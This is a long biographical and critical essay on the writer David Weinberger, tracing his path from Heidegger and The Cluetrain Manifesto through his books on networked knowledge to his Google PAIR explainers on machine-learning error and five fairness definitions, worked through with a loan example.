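# David Weinberger: From The Cluetrain Manifesto to Writing on Machine Learning

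## From teaching philosophy to The Cluetrain Manifesto

David Weinberger (born 1950) is an American writer with a doctorate in philosophy who has focused for most of his working life on how new technologies change people's ideas. He taught philosophy, moved into software marketing, and in 1999 helped write *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, an online attack on how companies talk to their customers, which became a bestselling business book. Since 2004 he has held posts at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's institute for internet studies. According to the center, he turned to the philosophical implications of artificial intelligence in 2016. MIT Press scheduled his sixth book on technology, *Beautiful Particulars*, for 3 November 2026.

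Much of his recent work concerns machine learning, which means building software by having it find patterns in data instead of having people write its rules. To filter junk e-mail, for example, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as blocking any message that contains certain words. With machine learning, the programmer supplies thousands of messages already marked as junk or not, and the software adjusts a large set of numbers until its sorting agrees with the marks. Those numbers are the model, which turns an input (a new message) into a prediction or other output (junk or not). An explanation of a model is an account of why it produces its outputs, in terms a person can follow. A few hand-written rules can serve as their own explanation, but often nobody can explain a model with millions of numbers, because the individual numbers do not correspond to reasons anyone would recognise.

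Weinberger came to machine learning in his sixties. The philosophy he brought to it goes back to his first year at college.

### Heidegger's "world"

In 1968 Weinberger was a despairing freshman at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania. As Weinberger (2016) recalls in *David Weinberger on Martin Heidegger*, he had convinced himself that people project all meaning onto things. A fork is a fork only because we see it as one; if we were the size of field mice, it would be a seesaw. If a fork has no real meaning, he reasoned, it is hard to see why anyone should become a doctor instead of a bank robber. The same belief made him a pacifist, since killing a person would destroy the source of whatever value there is, although the belief also implied that this value was not real.

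A course taught by Joseph P. Fell on *Being and Time* (1927), by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, got Weinberger out of this despair. The despair rested on a picture of the mind that he had taken for fact, in which each of us sits inside our own head, looks at an inner image of an outer reality, and attaches a meaning to the image. Heidegger starts instead from what people do when they are not philosophising. Someone making breakfast or ducking under a branch attends to the things around her rather than to mental images, and she understands those things through what she is trying to do. She feels locked inside her head only when she stops to reflect. Philosophers work in that reflective state, and on Heidegger's account they mistook it for the normal one.

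From there he arrives at an unusual sense of the word "world." To understand a fork, a person has to know which foods it will pick up, how others at the table expect her to hold it, what hands are like, that people must eat and enjoy eating, and that food reaches the plate through a long chain of growing and selling. She doesn't need to know any agronomy, but without all those connections the fork would make no sense to her. The fork's meaning is its place in a web of uses and purposes, and Heidegger calls that whole web "the world." Most people use the word for the atoms and objects that would exist without us.

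Weinberger (2012), in *How meaning stuck*, a column for the trade magazine *KMWorld*, makes the same argument using a hammer, which is a tool for hanging pictures or, on a windy day, a paperweight. Meanings vary with the project, but nobody is free to make them up, because history and language settled most of them before we were born. In Heidegger's term, we are "thrown" into them. One could still object that a meaning shared by a whole culture is only a collective projection. Weinberger answers that the objection depends on assuming that only eternal and universal things are real, which he sees no reason to grant.

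Some of the worry remained and became the subject of his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. Phenomenology, the school to which *Being and Time* belongs, studies things as they show themselves in experience, and it risks reducing reality to appearance. In a September 2011 blog post, Weinberger wrote that his dissertation was about how phenomenology can account for things that show themselves as being more than what shows, such as the earth, which we experience as having been here before us and as going to outlast us. He added that the topic runs through all his books.

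Heidegger also changed how Weinberger thought about conversation. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a mathematical theory of how much information a telephone or telegraph line can carry. It included a simple diagram of a sender encoding a message, the signal crossing a noisy line, and a receiver decoding it. People soon took the diagram as a picture of human conversation, with ideas travelling from one head to another. Weinberger calls that picture misleading. When one student remarks on the beautiful morning and another says it is too bad about the exams, each is turning the other's attention to something in a situation they share and care about, not copying a mental image into the other's mind. In *The Language Thing* (2003), a post on his weblog, Joho the Blog, he further concluded that good language is ambiguous, since words depend on context just as hammers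 do.

Weinberger cautioned in that post that he had not read Heidegger in twenty years and was reporting what he thought he had learned. The same caution applies to all these accounts. He is also blunt about Heidegger's membership of the Nazi party. Americans in 1968 tended to excuse it as naivety, but research in the 1980s made that much harder.

### From the classroom to marketing

Most of the record of the next twenty years comes from Weinberger himself. He graduated from Bucknell in 1972, received his doctorate from Toronto in 1979, and taught for a year in Oregon. From 1980 to 1986 he was an assistant professor at Stockton State College in New Jersey, where he taught courses ranging from logic and existentialism to an introduction to computing. Still a pacifist, he helped found Concerned Philosophers for Peace and wrote *Nuclear Dialogues*, a book on the ethics of nuclear deterrence.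 From 1976 into the early 1980s he also wrote jokes for *Inside Woody Allen*, a newspaper comic strip about the comedian, supplying about half the material by his estimate.

Freelance journalism and humour led to a job writing marketing copy, and he worked in marketing for more than a decade before he wrote against corporate marketing. In 1986 he joined Interleaf, a Massachusetts company that made software for producing long technical documents. He started as a marketing associate and left in 1994 as vice president of strategic marketing and "Chief Philosophical Officer." He then set up a one-person consultancy, Evident Marketing. In 1995 and 1996 he was also vice president of strategic marketing at Open Text, a Canadian company that sold early Web search and intranet software.

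### The Cluetrain Manifesto

The manifesto went up on the Web in March 1999. In his foreword to the later book, Thomas Petzinger of *The Wall Street Journal* says that its four authors worked it out in a long electronic conversation. Rick Levine was an engineer at Sun Microsystems, Christopher Locke was a consultant who had worked at IBM and MCI, and Doc Searls was a Silicon Valley publicist. Petzinger knew Weinberger's name from his commentaries on National Public Radio. The title comes from a veteran of a failing company, who said that the clue train had stopped there four times a day for ten years and the company never took delivery. The manifesto has ninety-five theses, the same number as Martin Luther's.

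Cluetrain's *95 Theses* are mostly a sentence or two long and often repetitive, but they make an argument, which opens with "Markets are conversations." The claim is partly historical. A market was once a place where people met and talked about the goods, and makers were there to answer for their work. *EZ Answers* (Locke and Weinberger, 1999) adds that as trade routes lengthened, producers grew distant from their buyers and marketing became a channel between them. Mass media then made the communication one-way.

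The Cluetrain Manifesto argues that the internet lets buyers talk again, and to each other. They get better information and support from other customers than from vendors. Together they learn more about a company's products than the company knows, and they tell everyone. Compared with this ordinary speech, the prose of mission statements and brochures starts to sound inhuman. The fifteenth thesis predicts that in "just a few more years" it will seem as artificial as the language of the eighteenth-century French court. By the seventy-fourth, the theses are written in the voice of the market, whose members declare themselves immune to advertising.

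Employees go through the same change. They talk on company intranets much as customers talk on the Web. The Cluetrain Manifesto describes the two groups as having one conversation, with frightened managers in the middle of it, and advises those managers to get out of the way. Its fortieth thesis is that a company will die if it belongs to no community of people talking to one another.

Much of this is plausible, but it is a large step from customers comparing notes to advertising losing its influence, and the theses assert it more than they argue for it. People can discuss cars with strangers online and still buy the one they saw on television. *The Cluetrain Manifesto* (Levine, Locke and colleagues, 1999), published in 2000 under a 1999 copyright, expanded the theses into seven chapters. In the first, Locke comes close to conceding the point when he observes that Yahoo was describing itself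 as a media company, in television's vocabulary of brands and eyeballs, and that this was working. He responds by predicting that newcomers would arrive online expecting slow television, hear other people laughing at the corporate websites, and soon join in.

Weinberger wrote the second and fifth of the seven chapters alone. He wrote the fourth, on markets as conversations, with Searls, and the sixth with Locke.

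In his second chapter, *The Longing*, Weinberger (1999) argues that nobody knows what the Web is for, so people's eagerness for it must come from something missing elsewhere. He traces this lack to management. A managed life offers protection from risk, things that work, some guarantee of fairness, and attention left over for whatever people choose. In exchange, people give up their own way of speaking, at least during working hours, and write memos that could have come from anyone. The Web appeals to them because it gives them a public place to sound like themselves. He calls the belief that a business can be managed a denial of the "facticity" of our lives, using Heidegger's term for the circumstances a person does not choose.

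In *The Hyperlinked Organization*, Weinberger (1999) applies this idea to companies. He says that a business is usually pictured as a fort, with a king, a court and high walls, and that the opposite of a fort is a conversation. An organisation chart is planned from above and puts power at the top, whereas people make hyperlinks one at a time, without a plan or permission, according to what they know and care about. In Weinberger's view the real business is the set of connections among people, so links and the talk that follows them replace the chart whether or not anyone redraws it. The chapter never mentions Heidegger, but its outlook is recognisably the one Weinberger took from Fell's course, that people become individuals only within groups and are linked by what they care about.

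He then lists seven traits of the Web, among them that it has no centre, no clear borders, and is always partly broken, and he claims that it is "infecting organizations with the characteristics of its own architecture." His evidence is a handful of cases. When Sun Microsystems counted its intranets, it found eight hundred. Texas Instruments set up an official intranet, invited existing internal sites to register, and had two hundred and fifty within months. At Lucent Technologies, dozens of engineers on a team of five hundred added pages to the project site, some with pictures of their dogs, and the team leader gave this openness a good part of the credit for the project's success. Weinberger admits that these are all technology companies. The cases are good evidence that employees will build their own channels when the tools are cheap. They are much weaker evidence that hierarchy gives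 way as a result, and all three firms kept their managers.

### Critics and second thoughts

Petzinger wrote an admiring column in the spring of 1999, thousands of people signed the manifesto online, and the book sold very well. *Manifestly Clueless* (2000), a review in *MIT Technology Review*, was more critical. The reviewer credited the authors with noticing that the internet was shifting knowledge and power towards customers and employees, and reported rethinking how to edit an industry website because of them. But the reviewer wrote that the ninety-five theses came down to a few ideas and "the rest is attitude," and that at book length the attitude became smug, the same fault the authors found in companies. The reviewer advised readers to skip the book and read the website twice.

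That is mainly a complaint about tone. Melinda Kreth, reviewing the book for *Business Communication Quarterly* in December 2000, made a more damaging one, that the authors treat "voice" as the expression of a self and not as something a speaker shapes for an audience. If Kreth is right, a company can learn to sound human just as it learned to sound corporate, and the manifesto's test for telling the two voices apart fails. The authors had partly anticipated this by insisting, in the thirty-third thesis, that a human voice is no "parlor trick." Weinberger seems less sure in his own chapter. He ties voice to the "authentic self," but a few paragraphs later he says that the Web also lets us be who we are not, if that is the voice we choose.

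Outsiders later disagreed about how the theses had fared. In *Advertising Age* in 2006, Steve Rubel thought the vision was coming true. *The Cluetrain Manifesto revisited* (2006), by a writer at Rubicon Consulting, went through all ninety-five theses and amended the first to say that online markets *can* be conversations. It found that most companies still ignored the advice, "to their detriment." In publicity for the tenth anniversary edition, the authors' literary agency made much the same point on Garamond Agency's *The Cluetrain Manifesto* page, which says that too many companies still ignore the idea that markets are made up of people. This is sensible publicity but an awkward defence of the forecast, because the theses had said that companies which failed to listen would not last, and ten years later many that hadn't listened were evidently still in business.

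On 16 June 2009 Searls and Weinberger, both by then fellows at Harvard, took part in a tenth-anniversary discussion of *The Cluetrain Manifesto* there with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The Berkman Klein Center billed it as "Cluetrain at 10: So How's Utopia Working Out for Ya?" and listed "cyberutopianism" among the topics.

In January 2015 the two posted a sequel, *New Clues*. They stood by the claim that markets are conversations and complained that marketers had begun imitating conversation in order to sell, so Kreth's objection had in effect come true. They also contrasted the Web, where any page can link to any other, with apps that keep people inside. In June Weinberger published "The Internet That Was (and Still Could Be)" in *The Atlantic*. In 1999 he had claimed that the Web's architecture passes its character on to those who use it. By 2015 most people reached the internet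 through the services of a few large companies, built on top of that architecture, and he had to ask whether its openness still affected them. He kept the original idea but was less confident that it would prevail on its own.

The Cluetrain Manifesto was early and right in saying that customers would inform one another in public and that companies would lose control of what people said about their products. It was wrong to conclude that corporate messages would therefore stop working. Google and Facebook came to host a large share of these conversations and made most of their money by selling advertising alongside them.

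### Small Pieces Loosely Joined and the Dean campaign

Weinberger's first book of his own about the Web, *Small Pieces Loosely Joined* (2002), takes its title from a phrase in both of his solo chapters, where he described the Web and the companies it was changing as collections of small pieces loosely joining themselves. He dropped the business advice. According to the publisher's description, which the Berkman Klein Center reproduces, the book explains how the Web is changing basic concepts such as space, time, self and knowledge. Several of these were already among the seven traits: links, not distance, determine a Web page's neighbours, readers come and go at their own pace, and the Web works even though it is never finished or free of faults.

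His college reading also comes back most openly in this book. If the world is a web of meanings that people share because they care about things, then the Web, whose pages people link because they care about them, looks a good deal like it. Weinberger has said the book explains the Web's appeal by arguing that it expresses human existence more faithfully than what came before. One can doubt that, since people also make links for money or out of spite, and he writes little about either in his 1999 chapters. But this claim differs from the manifesto's and does not depend on what happens to advertising.

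Weinberger soon had a chance to try the ideas outside business, as the unpaid senior internet adviser to Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. The campaign of Dean, a former governor of Vermont, was raising money and organising volunteers online to a degree that was new in American politics. Dean lost the nomination to John Kerry. Weinberger took up his fellowship at Harvard in 2004.

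## Networked knowledge at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Library Innovation Lab

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society began at Harvard Law School in the 1990s and later became a university-wide institute. Its fellows, who include academics, lawyers, programmers, journalists and activists, study how the internet affects society and what laws and policies should follow. Weinberger was a fellow there, then a senior researcher, and is now an affiliate.

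Weinberger began by leading open discussions at the Berkman Klein Center under the name "Web of Ideas." The center's calendar lists one in October 2004 on objectivity, truth and blogs. It covered Wikipedia's decision to freeze its page on George W. Bush, which supporters and detractors were rapidly rewriting. In January 2005 he asked what would happen to knowledge, and to the institutions it shapes, if the basic principles of organisation changed. That session had the same title as his next book, *Everything Is Miscellaneous*. In the spring of 2008 he and John Palfrey, the center's executive director, taught "The Web Difference" at the law school, a course on whether the internet is exceptional and what that would mean for the law.

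Weinberger held several other posts alongside this one. He lists two years as a Franklin Fellow at the US State Department (2010–12) and a 2015 fellowship at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the press and politics. He wrote there about news media as open platforms, according to the center's *David Weinberger* page. He taught courses on the internet and technology at Harvard Extension School between 2017 and 2020. Since February 2024, he has been a researcher at Harvard's metaLAB.

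### Everything Is Miscellaneous

*Everything Is Miscellaneous* (2007) opens with a prologue, *Information in Space*, in which Weinberger visits the full-sized mock-up store where the office-supply chain Staples tests its layouts. A typical Staples stocks 7,200 items. Someone who comes in for fifteen of them has to get past the other 7,185, and the staff can put hardly anything in two places, because every duplicate takes up shelf space and needs restocking. An online shop has neither problem. It can list blank CDs with the paper, the software and the disc burners, and show each customer a different arrangement.

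Weinberger thinks there is no single order of knowledge in which everything has one correct place. He argues more broadly that people have organised ideas under the same physical limits as office supplies. A book can stand in only one place, so librarians had to decide what each book was mainly about, and it came to seem natural that everything has one correct place.

The book's first chapter, *The New Order of Order*, describes three ways of organising. People can arrange things themselves, as on a shelf, or arrange written information about those things, as in a card catalogue. Once both are digital, people can leave everything in one pile and let each user sort it on demand. A field guide to birds, an example Weinberger had used in *The Boston Globe* in 2005, illustrates the difference.

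The Dewey Decimal Classification, which Melvil Dewey introduced in 1876, gives each subject a number and shelves books in numerical order, so that neighbouring books share a subject. The 500s are science and the 590s are animals. OCLC, the library cooperative that maintains the system, defines 598 as birds. Digits after the decimal point narrow the subject further, and .097 means North America. Wake County Public Libraries, in North Carolina, keep the *Peterson Field Guide to Birds of North America* at 598.097. It sits among other bird books, so a reader browsing the illustrated art shelf won't find it, even though Roger Tory Peterson's paintings are a good reason to own it.

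A card catalogue lists the same book in a few more places. The Wake County record has an author, a title, a series and one subject heading, for the identification of North American birds. Each of these could have its own card pointing to 598.097. Cataloguers can add more headings, up to ten per book at the Library of Congress, but every extra card takes work and makes the drawers slower to search.

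A digital record has no such limit. In the *Globe* article, which Open Access News' *After the digitizing revolution, the metadata revolution* (2005) excerpts at length, one person files a bird guide under natural history, another under great illustration, and Weinberger under "good eating." One record can hold all three labels, along with the name of a favourite marsh or of the cousin who borrowed the book. A computer can list the books under any of these labels in a moment, so nobody has to decide which label is right.

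The University of Southern Indiana's library shelves Weinberger's book at HD30.2, a Library of Congress number for management. The Dewey number in the same record, 303.48/33, would put it with books on how technology changes society.

Windley (2007), in a post also titled *Everything Is Miscellaneous*, explained after interviewing Weinberger that he criticizes classifying things in advance, before anyone knows what a user will want, rather than classification itself. For the same reason, King agreed with the book's claims in *Thoughts on Everything is Miscellaneous Part 1* but preferred the word "personal" to "miscellaneous."

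In *Taxonomies and Tags*, Weinberger uses an ice-cream stand to explain an intermediate case, faceted classification, which the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan invented in the early 1930s. Suppose the stand sells two flavours in three sizes, in a cup or a cone. In a fixed hierarchy, the customer chooses the flavour, then the size, then the container, so there is only one route to a large cup of chocolate. Faceted classification records each property separately and lets the customer start with any of them. Weinberger counts three routes to the same cup, one for each starting point. If the customer can also choose the order of the other two properties, there are six. But somebody still has to decide beforehand which properties count. Tags, the short labels that users make up themselves, remove that restriction as well.

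### Who supplies the labels, and who checks them

Tom Wilson, who reviewed the book in June 2007 for Information Research, the journal he edited, objected that somebody has to do a lot of work to make the disorder usable. A search for a Civil War soldier finds a picture only if a person has already labelled it with those words, probably from an agreed list. Wilson thought Weinberger had not engaged with this work, but the first chapter describes it in some detail. At Corbis, Bill Gates's picture agency, nine full-time cataloguers typically gave each digital image ten to thirty terms from a list of 61,000. Weinberger treats Corbis as a halfway case and prefers Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users had uploaded more than 225 million pictures and labelled them however they liked, without professional cataloguers.

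So he expects users to handle the supply, but it is less clear who checks the results. An earlier Berkman paper, *Tagging and Why It Matters* (Weinberger, 2005), describes the difficulties. A search for the tag "London" brings up Jack London and London, Ontario, and misses photos tagged "Carnaby Street" or "Londres." Spammers mislabel things to attract attention. Popular labels also crowd out the rest, since anyone who wants others to find a photo of San Francisco will avoid calling it "Frisco." Weinberger expected statistical software to connect variant labels and catch much of the spam. As for what the software missed, he asked whether someone with 250,000 photos of London really needs another 50,000, though he acknowledged that a lawyer searching for precedents does need the missing results.

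That is a good answer for someone who wants a picture of London, but it does not help when labels are wrong. People often mistake a house finch for a purple finch, and Peterson's field guide is useful because he knew the difference. A photo with the wrong name will mislead a beginner who searches for that bird, and counting labels corrects the error only if most of the other people who labelled the bird knew better.

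It can also be unclear what a label applies to. Weinberger wrote in the *Globe* that digital classification would need unique identifiers, and that the ISBN, the number on the back of a book, was only a start. It dates from the 1960s and identifies the book as a whole, not its chapters or illustrations. foy raises the same problem for music in *Everything is not miscellaneous*, asking whether a recording is the single, the album version, a bootleg or a live track. Someone has to classify these recordings in advance, by deciding which are the same item, before different people's labels can be pooled.

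Machine learning now does much of the work that Weinberger expected crowds to do. In 2007 he mentioned in passing that technology might get better at recognizing what a photo shows. Since 2015 Google Photos has let people search their untagged photos for dogs or beaches.

### The Library Innovation Lab

Weinberger got a chance to build some of this in 2010, when he and Kim Dulin became co-directors of the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, a small group of developers and designers at the law school. Zuckerman, reporting on a talk the two gave that year, traces the lab to Palfrey, who had left the Berkman Center to run the law school's library and wanted to rethink what libraries do. Weinberger and Dulin said that libraries have a lot of information about their holdings but are poor at helping people discover them. Scholars had little like the recommendations on Amazon or Netflix.

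The lab built StackLife, first called ShelfLife, which displayed library books on an on-screen shelf. According to the Harvard Gazette, it put the 12.3 million items in Harvard's 73 libraries on one virtual shelf. The shelf was turned on its side so that readers could easily read the spines as they scrolled. Clicking one of a book's subjects brought up a new shelf of everything Harvard held on that subject. A darker spine meant that the Harvard community had used the book more, as measured by its StackScore, which could include how often professors and students had checked it out.

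Infomalias' *David Weinberger on the Future of Libraries* (2011) quotes Weinberger as saying in a 2011 interview that works get their meaning from their connections to other works. He had learned from Heidegger that forks get their meaning in much the same way. StackLife made the idea visible with subject labels, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *StackLife DPLA* (2013) explains that cataloguers had assigned them. Readers contributed their borrowing history instead, which takes no effort to provide and is harder to fake than a tag. A drawback of the colouring is that it draws attention to books that people already read, whereas a reader browsing a real shelf sometimes pulls out one that nobody has opened in years.

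The lab's other main project, LibraryCloud, collected the libraries' descriptive records and made them available to other people's software, so that programmers outside the library could build their own ways of searching. In 2011 the lab entered both projects in a public call for prototypes by the Digital Public Library of America (DPLA). The DPLA was planning a free national collection that would gather records from libraries, archives and museums and point readers to digitised items online. Joho the Blog's *ShelfLife and LibraryCloud* announced that organisers had picked the two for consideration at an open meeting that October. By January 2012 the LibraryCloud team was going to work on the DPLA's platform. Weinberger convened the DPLA's technical workstream, the group concerned with how to build the system, from 2011 to 2013.

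The DPLA opened in April 2013 and featured a version of StackLife as an example of what others could do with its records. infoDOCKET's *Harvard Library Innovation Lab Launches StackLife* (2013) reports that this version included 1.7 million books from the DPLA and three other digital collections, all free to read with a click. The length of each book on the screen showed how long ago it was published. StackLife was a fair demonstration of Weinberger's argument, because one set of records now supported several quite different libraries.

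Weinberger left the lab in 2014. StackLife never replaced HOLLIS, Harvard's ordinary catalogue, but the lab released the code for anyone to use and still had a page about the project in July 2026. LibraryCloud, which was meant to let other people do the arranging, became a service of the Harvard Library.

### Too Big to Know

*Too Big to Know* (2012) moves from how people organise knowledge to what they think knowledge is. Weinberger sums up its argument as knowledge "taking on the properties of its new medium, the Net."

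Weinberger thinks people mistook the limits of paper for facts about knowledge. Printing costs money, so editors decide what is worth publishing. A book has to end somewhere, and its readers cannot reply in it. Its sources are in other books, perhaps in other cities. In his view, people therefore came to think of knowledge as a body of settled statements that gatekeepers had approved. They believed that an expert could master a field and that a reader who had looked something up could stop looking.

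The internet removes those limits. Nothing has to be left out for lack of space, so filters no longer discard what they reject. A search engine moves some pages to the front but keeps the rest available. Anyone can publish a reply, and links take the reader from a claim to its evidence and to people who dispute it. Weinberger concludes that knowledge online is found more in linked, disagreeing sources than in finished books or single experts, a view known as networked knowledge. An extract in *The Atlantic*, "To Know, but Not Understand," discussed computer models too complex for scientists to follow.

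In the 1970s American ornithologists merged the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole into one species, and in 1995 they separated them again. A printed guide has to follow one view until its next edition, while linked pages can give both, with the evidence for each, and leave the question open for as long as ornithologists do. On Weinberger's account, readers of those pages know that the boundary between the two birds is a matter of judgement, which the printed guide obscures.

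The argument is weaker when it moves from the medium to knowledge itself. Scholars contradicted one another in print for centuries, and any large library holds their conflicting books, so the network made disagreement easier to see but did not create it. Some disagreements online also get resolved. Wikipedia has one article on each subject, and its editors have to agree on the text. When they could not agree about George W. Bush, a case Weinberger brought to his seminar in 2004, the site locked the page. Wikipedia's discussion pages preserve the argument, but most people read only the article, much as they used to read only the encyclopedia.

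The book's subtitle ends with the claim that "the smartest person in the room is the room." This idea works in nearly the opposite way to the similar-sounding "wisdom of crowds," the subject of a 2004 book of that name by the journalist James Surowiecki. Surowiecki's best-known case comes from a livestock fair in 1906, where the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle guess was within one per cent of the truth. This method works when the question has a single answer and people guess independently, so that their errors cancel. Averaging discards the individual guesses, but in Weinberger's room the value lies in the differences between people, who talk to each other and follow each other's links. That contact would spoil Galton's experiment, but it would let a butcher explain to the others why the ox is heavier than it looks, which an average can't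 do.

Even when knowledge is networked, individuals have to decide what to believe, and the most serious objection to Weinberger's work on knowledge is that he overestimates their ability to do so. In an unsigned LibraryThing review of *Everything Is Miscellaneous* (2007), a public-library worker wrote that Weinberger assumes readers can search well and judge what they find. In the reviewer's experience at work, many can't, and people often take the first results over the best ones. The reviewer saw experts as guides whom readers need more as information grows, and thought Weinberger had portrayed them as dictators. The objection applies more strongly to *Too Big to Know*, where readers face open disagreement as well as unsorted information.

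Weinberger's best reply is in a July 2009 blog post, "Transparency is the new objectivity." He argued that newspapers asked readers to trust that a reporter had put personal bias aside because print gave readers no practical way to check. An online writer can link to sources and declare an interest, so readers can check for themselves. This is an improvement for readers who follow the links, but cranks can link to sources too, and the links may not help the library worker's patrons.

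### Echo chambers

If knowledge lives in a network of disagreement, it matters whether people encounter that disagreement. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that they increasingly would not. He objected to the idea of the "Daily Me," a newspaper that contains only what its reader has chosen, because a democracy needs its citizens to come across things they did not choose, and because people who talk only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. Sunstein and two colleagues tested the second claim in Colorado in 2005 by having small groups of liberals from Boulder, and separate groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, most people's private opinions had moved further towards their own side, and opinions within each group had become more uniform.

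Weinberger had long doubted the premise. In April 1995 he wrote "The Daily Me? No, the Daily Us" for *Wired*. His reply to Sunstein, "Pointing at the Wrong Villain," appeared in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* (July 2015, according to his own list of publications). His doubts come from his view of conversation as two people attending to something they already share. They need a common language, common interests and a great many common beliefs before they can usefully disagree, so conversation normally takes place in groups that mostly agree, both online and offline.

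Some evidence supports his view of how much the internet is to blame. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2011 that Americans' news reading online was less politically segregated than their face-to-face interactions with neighbours, co-workers and family, though their data came from before social media feeds became a main source of news. The Colorado result is harder to reconcile with his argument, because those groups had all the common ground he says conversation requires, and talking made them more extreme.

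## Writer-in-residence at Google and editor of MIT Press's Strong Ideas series

In June 2018, two years after he turned to artificial intelligence, Weinberger joined Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team as a part-time writer-in-residence at the company's offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. PAIR studies how people and AI systems work together and makes tools for software developers. In *Five types of AI fairness*, on Joho the Blog, he called the job a six-month experiment. Google renewed it, and he stayed until June 2020, according to imaginize.world's *Opening Possibilities in the Unanticipated World*.

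By his own account, he then held three more part-time posts. From July to December 2021 he worked with Google's Responsible Innovation group, writing "provocations" about the less obvious moral problems of machine learning models, especially large general-purpose ones. He worked with the Moral Imagination group from 2022 to 2024, and in 2024 he was also a writer and editor for the Transparency group. His Berkman Klein Center profile lists the total as four years.

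### Explaining machine learning

Weinberger admitted in *Posts from inside Google*, on Joho the Blog, that "it's not clear what a 'writer in residence' does." Mostly he explained machine learning to people who, like him, had no technical training, and speculated publicly about how it might change their ideas.

The most useful of these explanations is Weinberger's post "Machine Learning's Triangle of Error," from *AI Outside In*, a three-part series for a Google site. Many models are classifiers, which sort inputs into bins. A classifier that sorts photos of faces into smiling and not smiling can put an unsmiling face in the smiling bin, which specialists call a false positive and Weinberger calls a false alarm. It can also leave a real smile out of that bin, which specialists call a false negative and Weinberger calls a missed target.

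The model also gives each photo a confidence score, and people decide what score a photo needs to count as smiling. In Weinberger's example, a toothy grin gets nine out of ten and Clint Eastwood's faint smile gets five. A threshold of six excludes Eastwood and some unsmiling faces that also scored five. Lowering the threshold to five lets them all in. Better data can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold usually reduces one and increases the other.

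Whether false alarms or missed targets matter more depends on the task. A false alarm from an airport scanner means a pat-down for a passenger, while a missed target could mean the loss of an aeroplane. If a model recommends preventive surgery, a false alarm might lead to someone losing a healthy kidney. Weinberger argues that nothing in the model determines where the threshold should go, so a person has to decide what the system is for.

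He also tried to build his own model, which would suggest tags for photos. He planned to train it on tagged pictures from Flickr, whose user-made labels he had praised in *Everything Is Miscellaneous*. In July 2019 Weinberger began publishing "The Adventures of a TensorFlow.js n00b," a record of his mistakes with a PAIR program that trains models in a Web browser. Yannick Assogba, a PAIR software engineer, guided him through it.

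Weinberger and Assogba then made a podcast, *Tic-Tac-Toe the Hard Way*, which Google released in July 2020, just after the residency ended. Weinberger explained in *Getting beneath the usual machine learning metaphors*, on Joho the Blog, that Assogba helps him over nine episodes to train models that play tic-tac-toe and then a much harder version of it, and that their models compete at the end. The podcast is about the decisions people make when they train a model. Tic-tac-toe suits this well because listeners already know the rules. Even in such a simple game, somebody has to decide how much a draw is worth compared with a win, and a model trained mainly to avoid losing will play differently from one trained to win.

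Weinberger also edited PAIR's site on the publishing platform Medium, where he interviewed people from outside the company. In May 2020 he talked to the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi about what AI could learn from Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition in which a person becomes a person through other people. Weinberger had taken a similar view of individuals and groups from Heidegger.

### Five definitions of fair

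His best-known piece from Google, *Playing with AI Fairness*, appeared in September 2018 alongside PAIR's What-If Tool, a program that lets developers change a model's inputs and settings and see what happens. The tool had five buttons, each applying a different mathematical definition of fairness. Weinberger imagined a mortgage lender whose applicants are 30 per cent women asking five experts how to treat men and women fairly, with each expert defending one of the five definitions.

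The first expert wants the lender to be *group unaware*. The lender should remove gender and any proxies for it from the data, then hold everyone to the same threshold, such as 60 per cent confidence that the applicant will repay. This expert considers the result fair even if only men qualify. The second expert replies that the data reflect past disadvantages. For example, women are more likely to have gaps in their work history because of maternity leave, and those gaps may lower the scores a model gives them. She would allow *group thresholds*, under which the lender could require 60 per cent confidence for a man and 30 per cent for a woman.

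The third expert chooses *demographic parity*, which means that if women are 30 per cent of the applicants, they should be 30 per cent of the people approved. The fourth objects that a lender could achieve this by picking women at random. He prefers *equal opportunity*, which requires the lender to approve the same percentage of creditworthy men and creditworthy women. The fifth wants *equal accuracy*, which requires the lender's decisions, both approvals and denials, to be right equally often for each gender.

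Being group unaware and using group thresholds are ways of making decisions, whereas demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy are tests of the results. A lender might well use group thresholds to pass one of the tests.

Weinberger kept mathematics out of the essay, which makes the three tests easy to confuse. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for loans, 500 of the men and 200 of the women would repay, and the lender decides as follows.

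| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, denied | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, denied | 160 | 50 |
| All applicants | 700 | 300 |

Equal opportunity holds, because the lender approves 80 per cent of both the men and the women who would repay. Demographic parity fails, because the lender approves 440 of the 700 men (63 per cent) and 210 of the 300 women (70 per cent). Equal accuracy also fails, because the lender is right about 560 men (80 per cent) but only 210 women (70 per cent).

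These figures also show a mistake in the essay. Weinberger defines equal opportunity correctly at first. But when he contrasts it with equal accuracy, he writes that under equal opportunity the system will be wrong equally often about the men and the women it approves. In the example, 9 per cent of the approved men default (40 of 440) and 24 per cent of the approved women (50 of 210). Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay, and it doesn't limit how many others the lender approves. He also worries that the system might still deny deserving women more often than deserving men. Equal opportunity prevents this when denials are measured as a percentage of deserving applicants, and here the lender denies 20 per cent of the deserving in each group. On Joho the Blog he conceded that his explanations were less clear than he would have liked, even after a good deal of help from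 Google's developers.

Satisfying one measure can violate another. Suppose the lender raises the threshold for women and now rejects 40 of the 50 previously approved women who would default and 10 of the 160 who would repay. Its decisions are now correct for 240 of the 300 women, or 80 per cent, which satisfies equal accuracy. But it approves only 75 per cent of the women who would repay, compared with 80 per cent of the men who would, so it fails equal opportunity. The approval rate for women also falls to 53 per cent, which is further from the men's rate than before.

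A model that never made a mistake would not end the argument either. It would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, which means 71 per cent of the men and 67 per cent of the women, so demographic parity would fail. The third expert would still disagree with the fourth and fifth about whether a lender may act on a difference in repayment or should offset it because it comes from past unfairness.

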